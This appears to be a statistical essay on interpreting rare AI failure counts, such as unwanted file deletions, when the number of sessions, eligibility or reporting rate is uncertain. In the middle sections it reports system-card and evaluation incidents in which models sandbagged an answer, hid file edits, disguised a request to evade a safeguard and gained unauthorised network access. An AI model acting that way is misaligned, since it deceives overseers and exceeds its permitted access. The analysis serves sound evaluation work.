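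With one deletion and N uniform from zero to B, the result can depend heavily on B. The ratio against the claim is 53 if B is 10,000, 2.1 if it is 100,000, 0.038 (26 to 1 for the claim) if it is a million, and 0.01 (100 to 1 for the claim) if it is ten million. The log-uniform distribution gave ratios of 1.4 and 0.91 for the last two bounds. A uniform distribution puts 90% of its probability on the top tenfold range, so a customer who uses it with a bound of ten million is assuming a 90% chance that there were more than a million sessions. If she has no evidence of heavy use, she is counting clean sessions in the developer's favor that may never have happened.

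Repeated counts would remove the need for a bound if failures were common. Suppose each of N appliances has a 30% chance of needing repair in any week. The weekly counts then have a mean of N × 0.3 and a variance of N × 0.3 × 0.7, so the variance is 0.7 times the mean. We can estimate the failure rate from that ratio, then divide the mean by the rate to estimate N. Even this works poorly with little data. Raftery tested his method on eight particularly difficult sets of simulated counts. One set had 15 counts, a true N of 48 and a 6% chance of success, and his 80% range for N ran from 6 to 35. Over 2,000 simulations less selected for difficulty, his ranges contained the true value about as often as they should.

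This approach is impractical for rare failures. The variance is 0.9999 times the mean at the sceptic's rate and 0.999999 times the mean at the claimed rate. An observer would need about 200 million weekly counts to reduce the random error in that ratio to the size of the difference. Xu, Sun and He (2013) note that Bayesian estimates of a population's size are sensitive to the prior, especially when there are few sampling occasions or the chance of capture is small. A single news story about a one-in-a-million failure is an extreme case of both, with one sampling occasion and a tiny chance of capture.

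### A best guess with an error margin

When an outsider has a best guess of N and a rough idea of how far off it might be, a Gamma distribution for N gives a formula without an integral. If the distribution has mean m and shape s, its standard deviation is m/√s, which equals the mean when s = 1 and a fifth of the mean when s = 25.

The average of e^(−N × p) over this distribution is (1 + p × m/s)^(−s). Differentiating with respect to p and multiplying by −p turns this into the average of N × p × e^(−N × p), which is the probability of exactly one failure:

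P(one failure | p) = p × m × (1 + p × m/s)^(−(s + 1))

The likelihood ratio is therefore

LR = (p1 / p0) × ((1 + p0 × m/s) / (1 + p1 × m/s))^(s + 1)

| Standard deviation of N | Shape (s) | Mean of 10,000 | Mean of 100,000 | Mean of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (N known) | infinite | 37 | 0.005 | practically 0 |
| A fifth of the mean | 25 | 36 | 0.018 | practically 0 |
| Half the mean | 4 | 33 | 0.22 | 0.00003 |
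| Equal to the mean | 1 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Twice the mean | 0.25 | 14 | 1.5 | 0.42 |

With a mean of 10,000, uncertainty about N hardly weakens the case against the claim, and an error margin of half the mean lowers the ratio only from 37 to 33. With a mean of 100,000, the same margin reduces the support for the claim from 200 to 1 to less than 5 to 1, and a margin as large as the mean (s = 1) removes it. The support depended on a long run of sessions without a failure, and a wide distribution leaves a fair chance that the run was short. When s = 1, there is about a 10% chance that N was below 10,000.

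As s grows, the formula approaches the likelihood ratio for a known number of sessions. As s shrinks towards zero, the Gamma density approaches 1/N, and the ratio approaches 1 for any pair of rates. In between, one failure can support the claim only to a limited degree, however large the mean, because the ratio can't fall below (p0/p1)^s. This limit is 1 in 100 for s = 1 and about 1 in 3 for s = 0.25.

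Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they know only roughly how many hours a machine has run. *Uncertainty in counts and operating time in estimating Poisson occurrence rates* (Martz and Hamada, 2003) covers the harder case in which the number of failures is also uncertain.

### P-values with an unknown count

The p-value for the claim grows with N, from 1.0% at 10,000 sessions to 63% at a million. A critic who won't put a distribution on N, but wants to accuse an honest developer at most 5% of the time, therefore has to use the largest plausible N.

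The cautious test therefore rejects the claim only if B × p0 is below 0.0513. This product is the number of failures expected under the claim if the system had as much use as anyone can credibly suggest. For a claim of one in a million, the critic must show there were fewer than 51,300 sessions. A range from 1,000 to 100,000 isn't enough, because the p-value at the upper end is 9.5%.

The developer needed 4.74 million sessions to support the claim at the same level, so when N is uncertain, its smallest plausible value has to exceed 4.74 million. A 95% confidence interval that is valid for every count between A and B runs from 0.0253/B to 5.57/A. For 1,000 to 100,000 sessions, the interval runs from 1 in 3.95 million to 1 in 180, which excludes few of the proposed rates.

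One could instead average the p-value over a distribution for N. For the log-uniform distribution from 1,000 to 100,000, the averaged p-value is 2.1%, so this test would reject the claim that the cautious test did not reject. But its 5% error rate holds only on average over the counts in that distribution. If there were 100,000 sessions, a developer whose claim was true would still see at least one deletion 9.5% of the time. The averaged p-value depends on a prior for N and gives up the main advantage that frequentists claim for their methods.

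A better compromise is available if the critic can estimate N from data, such as a survey of users. Suppose the survey gives an upper limit on N that is correct 99% of the time. The critic can compute the p-value at that limit and add 1% for the chance that the limit is wrong. If the limit is 40,000 sessions, the p-value is 3.9% and the total is 4.9%, so the critic can still reject the claim at the 5% level. This requires a real survey with an error rate that someone could check.

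The Bayesian and frequentist treatments agree more closely when N is uncertain than when it is known. In both, the case against the claimed rate depends on the largest N in the range, and the case for it depends on the smallest. However, when a large N is possible but unlikely, the cautious frequentist test gives it full weight, while the Bayesian average weights it by its probability.

### A published rate without a count

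These calculations apply to a rate in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model given to a limited set of partners. In internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. Anthropic puts the rate at under 0.001% of interactions (1 in 100,000).

It describes three cases. In the first, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method and reasoned that the answer it submitted shouldn't be too accurate. In the second, it found a way to edit files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. In the third, a safeguard stopped it from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get past it by disguising the request.

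The passage gives no total number of interactions, but the number of cases and the ceiling on their rate imply a minimum. If x cases are less than a fraction c of all N interactions, then N must be greater than x/c. Three cases and a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 imply more than 300,000 interactions. Anthropic mentions "a few rare instances", and if there were five, the minimum would be 500,000.

The published information gives a minimum for N but no maximum. Three cases in 300,001 interactions and three in 30 million would both be under 0.001%, although the second rate is 100 times lower. The first early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026, and the system card came out six weeks later, on 7 April. Over those six weeks, 300,000 interactions would be about 7,000 a day, and 30 million about 700,000. Outsiders cannot easily rule out the higher figure, because staff let the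 model work with little supervision and it can start further agents of its own.

Even for the earlier versions, the 0.001% ceiling means less if N was close to the minimum of 300,000. Three cases in 300,000 interactions are consistent with a true rate as high as 0.0026%, the one-sided 95% upper limit. To put that limit below 0.001%, Anthropic would have needed about 775,000 interactions with only three cases. With 300,000, "under 0.001%" would correctly describe the interactions that took place but would be a weak basis for predicting the next 300,000.

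Anthropic's second figure is lower. Automated monitoring after the fact found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If the plural means at least two cover-ups, there were more than two million transcripts. A transcript may not be the same unit as an interaction, so the two minimums can't be combined. The monitoring found no clear cover-up by the final version, but the passage doesn't give the number of transcripts from that version. By the rule of three, it would take about three million transcripts from the final version, with no cover-ups among them, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one in a million, even if the monitoring missed nothing.

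For other behaviours, the system card gives either a ceiling on the rate or a count. Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in under 0.01% of completions, the model's individual outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002%, so there were at least 500,000 other completions for each dishonest one. The card also reports "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use, and fewer than ten attempts to manipulate an AI judge by inserting instructions into the work it was judging. It doesn't give the number of trials for those counts, so a reader can't turn them into rates.

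The passage on training is more useful. Anthropic's researchers reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts sampled from training and found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. If the percentages come from that sample and it contained 300,000 episodes, there were about 150 attempts and 30 successes, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 0.007% to 0.014%. "Several hundred thousand" is vague, but a true figure of 700,000 would only make the interval narrower. When there are dozens of failures, knowing the number of trials to within a factor of two or three is enough for most purposes.

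A single new case would be much harder to interpret. Suppose one of the partners reported a cover-up, and a critic used it to reject a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the partners' use. Under the cautious test, the critic would have to prove that all the partners together had run fewer than about 5,130 interactions, and a partner that reports a case may know only its own total. Anthropic also warns that the rate may be higher in other settings, such as those where the possibility of a cover-up is more salient. So even a rejection would show only that the internal rate doesn't carry over to the partners, and Anthropic never said it would.

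## When the logged count is not the relevant count

Suppose the developer publishes its complete log, which shows 1,000,000 sessions and one deletion without permission. At the claimed rate, we would expect one deletion, which matches the log. At the sceptic's rate of once in 10,000, we would expect a hundred, and seeing only one would be practically impossible. Both calculations assume that the assistant could have deleted files in every logged session.

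### Sessions in which the failure was impossible

The assistant can't delete files it has no permission to change, and many people use it only to ask questions about code. Suppose users gave it write access in 1% of the logged sessions. The log then contains 10,000 eligible trials, meaning sessions in which a deletion was possible. The other 990,000 sessions were certain to end without a deletion under both hypotheses, so they don't change the likelihood ratio. One deletion in 10,000 eligible sessions gives a likelihood ratio of 37 against the claim.

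| Share of sessions with write access | Eligible sessions | Likelihood ratio against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | practically 0 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.71 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 14 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 |

The ratio is 1 at 46,500 eligible sessions, which is 4.65% of all sessions. A developer that knows only that users grant write access in "a few per cent" of sessions therefore can't tell whether the deletion is evidence for or against its claim.

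The result also depends on which sessions the claim covers. The ratio of 37 applies if the developer claimed at most one deletion in a million sessions with write access. If the developer meant sessions of any kind, the sceptic's rate must also refer to sessions of any kind, and the log rules that rate out. The developer's claim is then consistent with the log, but it is much less informative for the people it matters to. One deletion in a million logged sessions is one in 10,000 sessions with write access, which is the sceptic's figure. At that rate, a customer who lets the assistant edit files in 1,000 sessions a year has about a 10% chance of an unwanted deletion each year. If she thought the claim described her own use, she would expect a 0.1% chance.

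A rate per logged session also changes when the mix of users changes. If the share of sessions with write access rose from 1% to 10%, the rate would rise to one in 100,000 even if the assistant stayed the same. The developer could lower it again by attracting more people who only ask questions.

Critics can shrink the count just as unfairly. Once they know the deletion happened while the assistant was reorganising a folder of links in one company's files, they can restrict n to sessions like that one. If they keep adding details, only the failed session remains, and the failure rate is 100%. To prevent this, both sides should define eligibility by a condition they can check for any session without knowing how it ended, such as whether the assistant had write access.

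The health care denominators that Santoro compares have the same weakness. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of model outputs, most of them in the background. His count of outputs includes those no clinician sees, which makes the rate of misleading advice look low because unseen outputs can hardly mislead a clinician. Counting patient encounters gives an encounter in which the AI system played a trivial part the same weight as one in which it drove the main clinical judgement. Counting decisions in which a clinician responds to a recommendation comes closest to counting eligible trials. Santoro says that most electronic health records don't yet flag such decisions, though better logging could fix that. He also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because an average over all patients can hide a much higher rate in one group.

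### Retries, automated traffic and pooled versions

Software generates many log entries with no user involved. A monitoring script that opens a session every minute to check that the assistant is running adds 525,600 sessions a year. If the log contains those and 30,000 customer sessions with write access, using the full count makes the deletion overwhelming evidence for the claimed rate over the sceptic's. If only the customer sessions are counted, the deletion favours the sceptic's rate by a ratio of 5.

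A program that resends a request after a timeout can log one task four times. If the assistant began the task afresh each time with write access, it had four chances to delete something, though those chances were hardly independent. If the requests never reached the assistant, it had no chance to delete anything. The developer's automated tests may give the assistant write access only to throwaway folders. These tests are useful evidence for a prior, but they don't belong in a count of customer sessions.

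A log that pools several versions of the assistant can mislead in either direction. Suppose ten versions each ran 10,000 eligible sessions, and the one deletion came from the latest. If all ten have the same failure rate, n is 100,000, and the deletion favours the claim over the sceptic's rate by 200 to 1. If the latest version has its own failure rate, only its 10,000 sessions are evidence about that rate, and the deletion favours the sceptic's rate over the claim by 37 to 1.

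A critic who singles out the latest version only after the deletion should allow for that choice. Suppose the critic's hypothesis is that one of the ten versions, each equally likely, deletes files once in 10,000 sessions, and that the other nine meet the claim exactly. The record is 37 times as probable as under the claim if the bad version is the one that deleted the files, and 0.37 times as probable if it is any particular one of the other nine. The average is (37.2 + 9 × 0.372) / 10, or about 4. The same log therefore favours the claim by 200 to 1 over the hypothesis that every version is bad, but favours the hypothesis that one version is bad by 4 to 1 over the claim. If one version is bad, there is a 92% chance that it is the latest. A critic who suspected the latest version in advance, for instance because the developer had just retrained it, could use the full ratio of 37.

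With p-values, the same choice is a multiple-testing problem. The latest version alone has a p-value of 1.0%, but if all ten versions fail at exactly the claimed rate, the chance that at least one of them deletes files is 9.5%.

### Usage missing from the log

A log can also omit usage, which makes an incident look like stronger evidence against the claim than it is. Some companies turn off usage reporting or run software on their own servers. Suppose the developer's log shows 10,000 eligible sessions, another 90,000 took place on such installations, and a customer reports a deletion. The evidence is 37 to 1 against the claim if we use the logged count, but 200 to 1 in its favour if we use the full 100,000.

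The sessions in n should be exactly those in which a deletion would have counted as a failure. The full count is therefore right only if a deletion in an unlogged session would also have come to light. If the developer learns of deletions only by searching its own log, the unlogged sessions could not have added to the failure count, and n is 10,000. If the reported deletion came from an unlogged session, the 10,000 clean sessions in the log are still evidence, but they only lower the ratio to 37% of what the unlogged sessions alone would give, and the number of unlogged sessions may be completely unknown.

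The two errors can occur together and partly cancel. If only 1% of a million logged sessions had write access, and the log captured half of all usage, there were about 20,000 eligible sessions, and the ratio is 14.

### Messages, sessions and users

Now suppose all million sessions were eligible and contained 20 million messages from 50,000 users. One deletion is then one in 20 million messages, one in a million sessions or one in 50,000 users. Changing the unit does not change the evidence if the claimed and rival rates are both converted to the new unit. The expected number of deletions under the claim is 1 in every case, and the rival rate is still 100 times the claimed rate, so the likelihood ratio is the same.

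Changing the unit of a claimed failure rate while keeping the number changes what one incident implies. If "at most one in a million" meant users, the expected number of deletions at the claimed rate would be 0.05, the p-value would be 4.9%, and the incident would be grounds for doubting the claim. If it meant messages, the expected number would be 20, and a single deletion would suggest that the true rate is far lower than claimed.

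Rates per user also hide large differences in use. At one deletion in a million sessions, someone who runs 20 sessions has a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing files, while a company account that runs 2,000 has a 1 in 500 chance. Rates per message reflect the amount of use better, but messages in the same session share a conversation and a folder, and often the same mistake, so they are less likely to be independent than sessions or users.

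### Trials that fail together

The binomial formula assumes independent trials. Survey statisticians, who often sample several people from one household, correct for violations of this assumption with the design effect. Suppose trials come in clusters of m, each trial has variance v, and any two trials in a cluster have correlation r. The variance of the number of failures in a cluster is the sum of m variances and m × (m − 1) covariances:

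m × v + m × (m − 1) × r × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of turns (steps by the assistant) in a session and r is the correlation between turns in the same session. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be about as informative. For sessions of 100 turns with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or about 11.

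Suppose the developer's claim and the sceptic's rate both refer to turns, and the log shows one failure in 100,000 turns. If turns are independent, the failure favours the claim by 200 to 1. With a design effect of 10.9, the log is equivalent to about 9,200 independent turns, and the ratio becomes 40 to 1 against the claim. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.1 means that once one turn in a session has failed, each of the others has about a 10% chance of failing. If every session with any failures contains about 11 of them, the sceptic's rate of one failed turn in 10,000 implies that about one session in 1,090 has failures. The log covers 1,000 sessions, so the sceptic should expect about one session with failures.

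This approximation is fairly rough for rare failures. It counts the bad session as one failure and assumes that all bad sessions contain the same number of failures. If the log shows that the other 99 turns in the session went well, clustering is probably weaker than that. The correction also depends on which trials are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1 between neighbouring turns and falls towards zero with distance, the design effect for a long session is about 1.2 instead of 11.

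Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model of neighbouring trials due to Klotz. Each trial fails with probability p, and a failure is followed by another with probability q. For the overall rate to stay at p, a success must be followed by a failure with probability (1 − q) × p / (1 − p). The trials are independent if q = p, and failures cluster if q is larger. The probability of n trials without a failure is

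(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − q) × p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

If q = 1, this equals 1 − p for any number of trials. The system then either always fails or never does, so trials after the first add no information.

The same model gives a simple result for one isolated failure among many successes. For small rates, the likelihood ratio is approximately

(p1 / p0) × exp(−(1 − q) × n × (p1 − p0))

so clustering multiplies the effective number of trials by 1 − q. With 100,000 trials, the ratio is 0.005 if failures are independent, 0.71 if q = 0.5 and 37 if q = 0.9. This assumes the same q under both hypotheses. A sceptic who assumes clustering only for the sceptic's own rate gets less from it. At q = 0.9, nine failures out of ten should be followed directly by another, so an isolated one is itself surprising, and the ratio is about 0.4, slightly in favour of the claim.

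Salako and Zhao apply conservative Bayesian inference to the case where an assessor can only state how likely test results are to be positively or negatively correlated. Under the worst prior, results are perfectly positively correlated at some failure rates above the permitted limit, so bad software easily passes a long test. Results are negatively correlated at some rates below the limit, which makes a clean record less likely for good software. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

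Their later paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, finds that the assumption is sometimes conservative. It also finds that a record with some failures can justify more confidence than one with none. The Klotz model suggests why, since a failure followed by a success rules out perfect correlation, which a clean record can't do. If assessors begin with too little confidence, successful tests will eventually reduce it, because a long clean run comes to look more like a sign of correlation than of reliability.

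Salako and Zhao accept independence as a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. New sessions of a coding assistant are closer to independent than successive turns in one session, but they aren't fully independent, because a faulty release affects all of them at once.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic has published counts in which most of these problems occur together. In July 2026, it searched its cybersecurity evaluations for runs (single attempts by a model at one test) in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 runs in which the model could have obtained internet access. That is one affected run in about 23,500,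 or one incident in about 47,000 runs.

The difference between those figures can determine whether a claimed failure rate is still plausible. If a developer had claimed a rate of at most one in 100,000 runs, we would expect at most 1.4 failures in a log of this size.

| What counts as one failure | Failures | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the claim is exactly true |
|---|---|---|---|
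| Each affected run | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 0.3% |
| Each incident | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 17% |
| The shared fault in the test setup | 1 | 1 in 141,000 | 76% |

Treating the six runs as independent is hard to defend. In four of them, the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, ran the same evaluation against the same target. All six took place in or through test environments from one outside partner, Irregular, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. A model tested there could fail in a way that was probably impossible in a properly sealed environment. The pooled rate also covers three models, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs for each. Claude Mythos 5 accounts for one affected run, so its observed rate would be 1 in 5,000 if it had 5,000 of the 141,006 runs, and 1 in 50,000 if it had 50,000.

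The more relevant denominator is the number of runs in Irregular's environments. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts incidents at "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations" but gives no total. The minimum total depends on what Irregular counts. It is more than 60,000 simulations if Irregular counts six affected runs, more than 30,000 if it counts three incidents, and more than 10,000 if it counts a single underlying fault. Irregular traces the case behind Anthropic's four runs to one scenario, which also led models from other customers to act outside the test. The scenario's full record is therefore longer than Anthropic's, and it probably contains more failures. Irregular says the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of the scenario's runs, but it doesn't give the number of runs.

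In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The total became seven runs and four incidents across four models, all in evaluations built by the same partner. The seventh run was not among the original 141,006, so that count is still the right denominator for the original six, but a rate based on seven needs a count that includes the missed transcripts.

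Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and logs from subagents (helper agents that a model starts). A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts would be one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than one in 23,500. The wider search makes a missed incident less likely, but most of those transcripts came from settings where nothing comparable could have happened. Runs and transcripts are also different units, since one run can produce several transcripts.

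Anthropic also recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The company is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. But if the 80% figure is even roughly right, the observed rate of one in 23,500 mostly reflects how rarely the models encountered such circumstances.

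The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four cases as one problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than "four independent model failures". The shared misconfiguration supports that reading, but the models' behavior also matters, because in most runs of the shared scenario they didn't take the opportunity the misconfiguration gave them. A regulator who wants to know how often test environments leak should count environments, but needs the number of runs in leaky environments to learn how a model behaves when one leaks.

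### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a far higher rate of unsanctioned behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs by seven models and identifies 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, which matches AISI's totals.

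| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, all models | 19 in 122 runs | 16 per 100 runs |
| Affected runs, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Affected runs, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Affected runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Affected runs, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The figure of 16 per 100 runs isn't a failure probability, because one run can contain several actions. A probability per action would require the total number of actions the agents took, including permitted ones. AISI says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The pooled 8.2% isn't a good estimate for any of the models. It is less than half the observed rate for Mythos 5 and almost three times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

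For Mythos 5, the exact 95% interval around 9 of 43 runs is 10% to 36%, assuming independent runs. The runs weren't independent, so the interval should be wider. According to AISI, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them, so one failure helped to cause others. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope, which matters for deciding whether to count those runs as eligible.

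AISI's rate of 8.2% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 runs, but the models didn't necessarily behave 1,900 times worse in AISI's tests. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's runs all came from one evaluation that deliberately allowed internet access, while Anthropic's came from many. Mythos 5 was in both sets of tests, but comparing its two rates would require knowing how many of its runs were in Irregular's misconfigured environments.

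## How the failure came to be reported

Anthropic and AISI found their incidents by searching the transcripts of their own tests, so they could count the runs in which something went wrong. A customer of the coding assistant is more likely to learn of a failure from a news story about someone who lost files. She then knows only that the assistant has deleted files at least once, whereas the likelihood ratios for exactly one deletion assume that there were no others.

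### At least one deletion

The probability of at least one failure in N trials is 1 minus the probability of none:

P(at least one failure | p) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N × p)

The likelihood ratio is this probability at the sceptic's rate divided by the same probability at the claimed rate.

| Sessions (N) | At least one deletion at the claimed rate | The same at the rival rate | Ratio for at least one | Ratio for exactly one |
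|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% | 95 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 63.2% | 64 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | 10.5 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | practically 100% | 1.6 | practically 0 |

The ratio for at least one deletion weakens as the number of sessions grows, but it never favours the claim, because a higher failure rate always makes at least one failure more probable. The support for the claim in the last column comes entirely from the other sessions, which the formula for exactly one deletion assumes had no deletions. If a developer with 100,000 sessions can show that the reported deletion was the only one, the ratio changes from 10.5 against the claim to 200 in its favour. With 10,000 sessions, the same proof only lowers the ratio against the claim from 64 to 37.

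If a customer is 90% confident in the claim, hearing a story about one failure lowers her confidence to 12% if the assistant had 10,000 sessions, 46% if it had 100,000, and 85% if it had a million. If she knows only that N is between 1,000 and 100,000, averaging over the possible counts as before gives a likelihood ratio of 29 against the claim, compared with 9.6 for exactly one deletion.

The probability of at least one deletion at the claimed rate is also the p-value for a single deletion. Under any rival rate that probability is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the p-value. That limit is 100 for 10,000 sessions, and 20 when the p-value is 5%. The ratio comes close to the limit only if the rival rate makes a deletion almost certain, and many customers would have noticed an assistant that bad.

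A reader therefore usually knows slightly more than "at least one". If she is sure she would have heard if there had been ten or more deletions, she knows there were between one and nine. With 100,000 sessions, this lowers the ratio from 10.5 to 4.8. With a million, the same observation is overwhelming evidence for the claim, because the sceptic's rate implies about 100 deletions. But she can treat other customers' silence as evidence in this way only if she would have heard about most deletions.

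### The chance that a failure becomes known

Many would not. Some users restore the file from a backup and forget about it, some blame themselves, and some companies keep quiet. The reporting probability, d, is the chance that a failure, once it has happened, is noticed and made known. If d is the same for every deletion and the reports are independent, a session leads to a reported deletion with probability p × d. The number of reports then follows the Poisson formula with N × p × d in place of N × p:

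P(k reports | p) = e^(−N × p × d) × (N × p × d)^k / k!

One report among N trials therefore behaves like one failure among N × d trials in which every failure is visible. For exactly one report the likelihood ratio is

LR ≈ (p1 / p0) × exp(−N × d × (p1 − p0))

Suppose there were a million sessions and each deletion had a 1% chance of being reported (d = 1%), so N × d is 10,000. At the sceptic's rate, we should expect about 100 deletions and one report. At the claimed rate, we should expect about one deletion, with a 1% chance that anyone would hear of it. A single report therefore counts against the claim by a ratio of 37. If every deletion became public, the same report would be overwhelming evidence for the claim. Poor reporting makes a single report count more against the claim because the lack of reports from the other sessions is weaker evidence that no deletions occurred in them.

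The formula contains p and d only as a product, so we can't estimate them separately from reports. We would expect the same number of reports from a rate of one in 10,000 with 1% of deletions reported as from a rate of one in a million with all of them reported. More reports would only make the estimate of the product more precise. Ten reports in a million sessions would show that p × d is near one in 100,000, but the true rate would be ten times higher if 10% of deletions were reported, and a hundred times higher if 1% were.

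But it could not be much lower, because d can't exceed 1. Genuine reports therefore give a valid lower limit on the failure rate even when nobody knows d. A hundred of them in a million sessions would refute the claim, however many deletions went unreported. An upper limit requires a value for d. After one report in 10,000 sessions, the 95% upper limit on p × d is 1 in 1,790, the same as for one failure with perfect reporting. If only 1% of deletions become known, the limit on p is about 1 in 18, which is too high to be useful.

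### Finding out how much goes unreported

Measurements of d are rare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere.

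An analyst can estimate d from this kind of overlap. Suppose a developer's scan of its logs finds 30 deletions, its support desk has complaints about 40, and 12 are on both lists. The support desk received complaints about 12 of the scan's 30, which suggests that d is 40% for complaints and that there were about 100 deletions in all. This assumes that deletions on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. If dramatic losses tend to appear on both, the estimate of d is too high and the estimated total is too low.

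Estimating d from a similar product is less reliable. If an audit of a rival assistant found ten deletions, one of which had become public, the exact 95% interval for d would run from 0.25% to 44.5%. For a product with a million sessions and one report, the likelihood ratio against the claim is 78 at the low end of that interval and practically zero at the high end. If all we know is that d lies between 0.1% and 10%, and we treat each tenfold range as equally plausible, the ratio is 9.6. That is the same as when d is known to be 100% and N is spread in the same way between 1,000 and 100,000.

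The reporting probability may also depend on the failure rate. Journalists might write about a deletion by an assistant with a spotless record but ignore another one by an assistant with a bad record. Suppose the reporting probability, d, is 1% at the sceptic's rate but 10% at the claimed rate. With a million sessions, the expected number of reports is 1 at the sceptic's rate and 0.1 at the claimed rate, and the ratio for exactly one report falls from 37 to 4.1.

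Some reports describe something other than a failure of the system, as TV4 said of its lost season. False reports matter most when the claimed rate is very low. Suppose the assistant has run 10,000 sessions and every genuine deletion becomes known, but users also wrongly blame it for their own mistakes, with 0.05 such reports expected over the period. At the claimed rate, a false report is then five times as likely as a real deletion. Allowing for false reports lowers the ratio for at least one report from 64 to 11, and it stays at 11 until someone checks whether the assistant deleted the files.

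### Products that come to notice because they failed

The customer would have been interested in the assistant whether or not it had failed, but a critic or a regulator often looks at a product because it failed. Suppose 200 similar products have run 10,000 sessions each, all their developers make the same claim, every deletion becomes known, and 10% of the products have the sceptic's rate. Of those 20 bad products, about 12.6 will have at least one reported deletion (20 × 63.2%). Of the 180 good ones, about 1.8 will (180 × 1.0%). A product with a reported deletion is therefore bad with probability 12.6/14.4, or about 88%.

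The p-value for each of these products is 0.01, which is not significant after correcting for multiple tests. When a critic runs 200 tests, the standard correction divides the 5% threshold by 200, which gives 0.00025. Without it, the critic could easily reject a true claim. Even if all 200 claims were exactly true, about two products would be expected to have a reported deletion, and there would be an 86% chance of at least one.

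The two answers differ because the correction limits the chance of making even one false accusation, while the 88% is the chance that a typical accusation is right. If a regulator accused all 14 or so products with a deletion, it would be right about roughly twelve and unfair to the developers of the other two. Whether it should accept that depends on how much harm a false accusation does, which is little if the regulator only asks for the logs and much more if it orders the product off the market.

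The 88% also relies on the assumption that 10% of the products are bad, which the critic has to get from somewhere.

| Share of products with the rival rate | Products out of 200 expected to have a deletion | Chance that one with a deletion is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1 | 6% |
| 1% | 3.2 | 39% |
| 5% | 8.2 | 77% |
| 10% | 14.4 | 88% |

The middle column can be compared with the actual number of products that have reported deletions. If 14 of the 200 do, a share of about 10% fits well. If only two do, that is what we would expect if every claim were true, and the critic has little reason to think that either product is bad. So a Bayesian needs no separate correction for testing many products, but does need to know about the products that never made the news. Someone who reads about one deletion without knowing whether there were five products or five hundred can't fill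 in this table.

The selection problem gets worse when some products are used much more than others. If the 20 bad products still have 10,000 sessions each, but 18 of the 180 good ones have a million each, about 11 of those 18 will have a reported deletion simply because they are popular. For a reader who doesn't know how much use each product has had, the chance that a product in the news is bad then drops from 88% to 49%.

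### Counting the failure twice, or not at all

If people discuss only products that have deleted something, every product under discussion has at least one deletion whatever its failure rate, so the likelihood ratio among those products is 1. A developer might conclude that the deletion carries no information. But that ratio must be combined with the right prior, which is the share of bad products among those being discussed, or 88% in the example.

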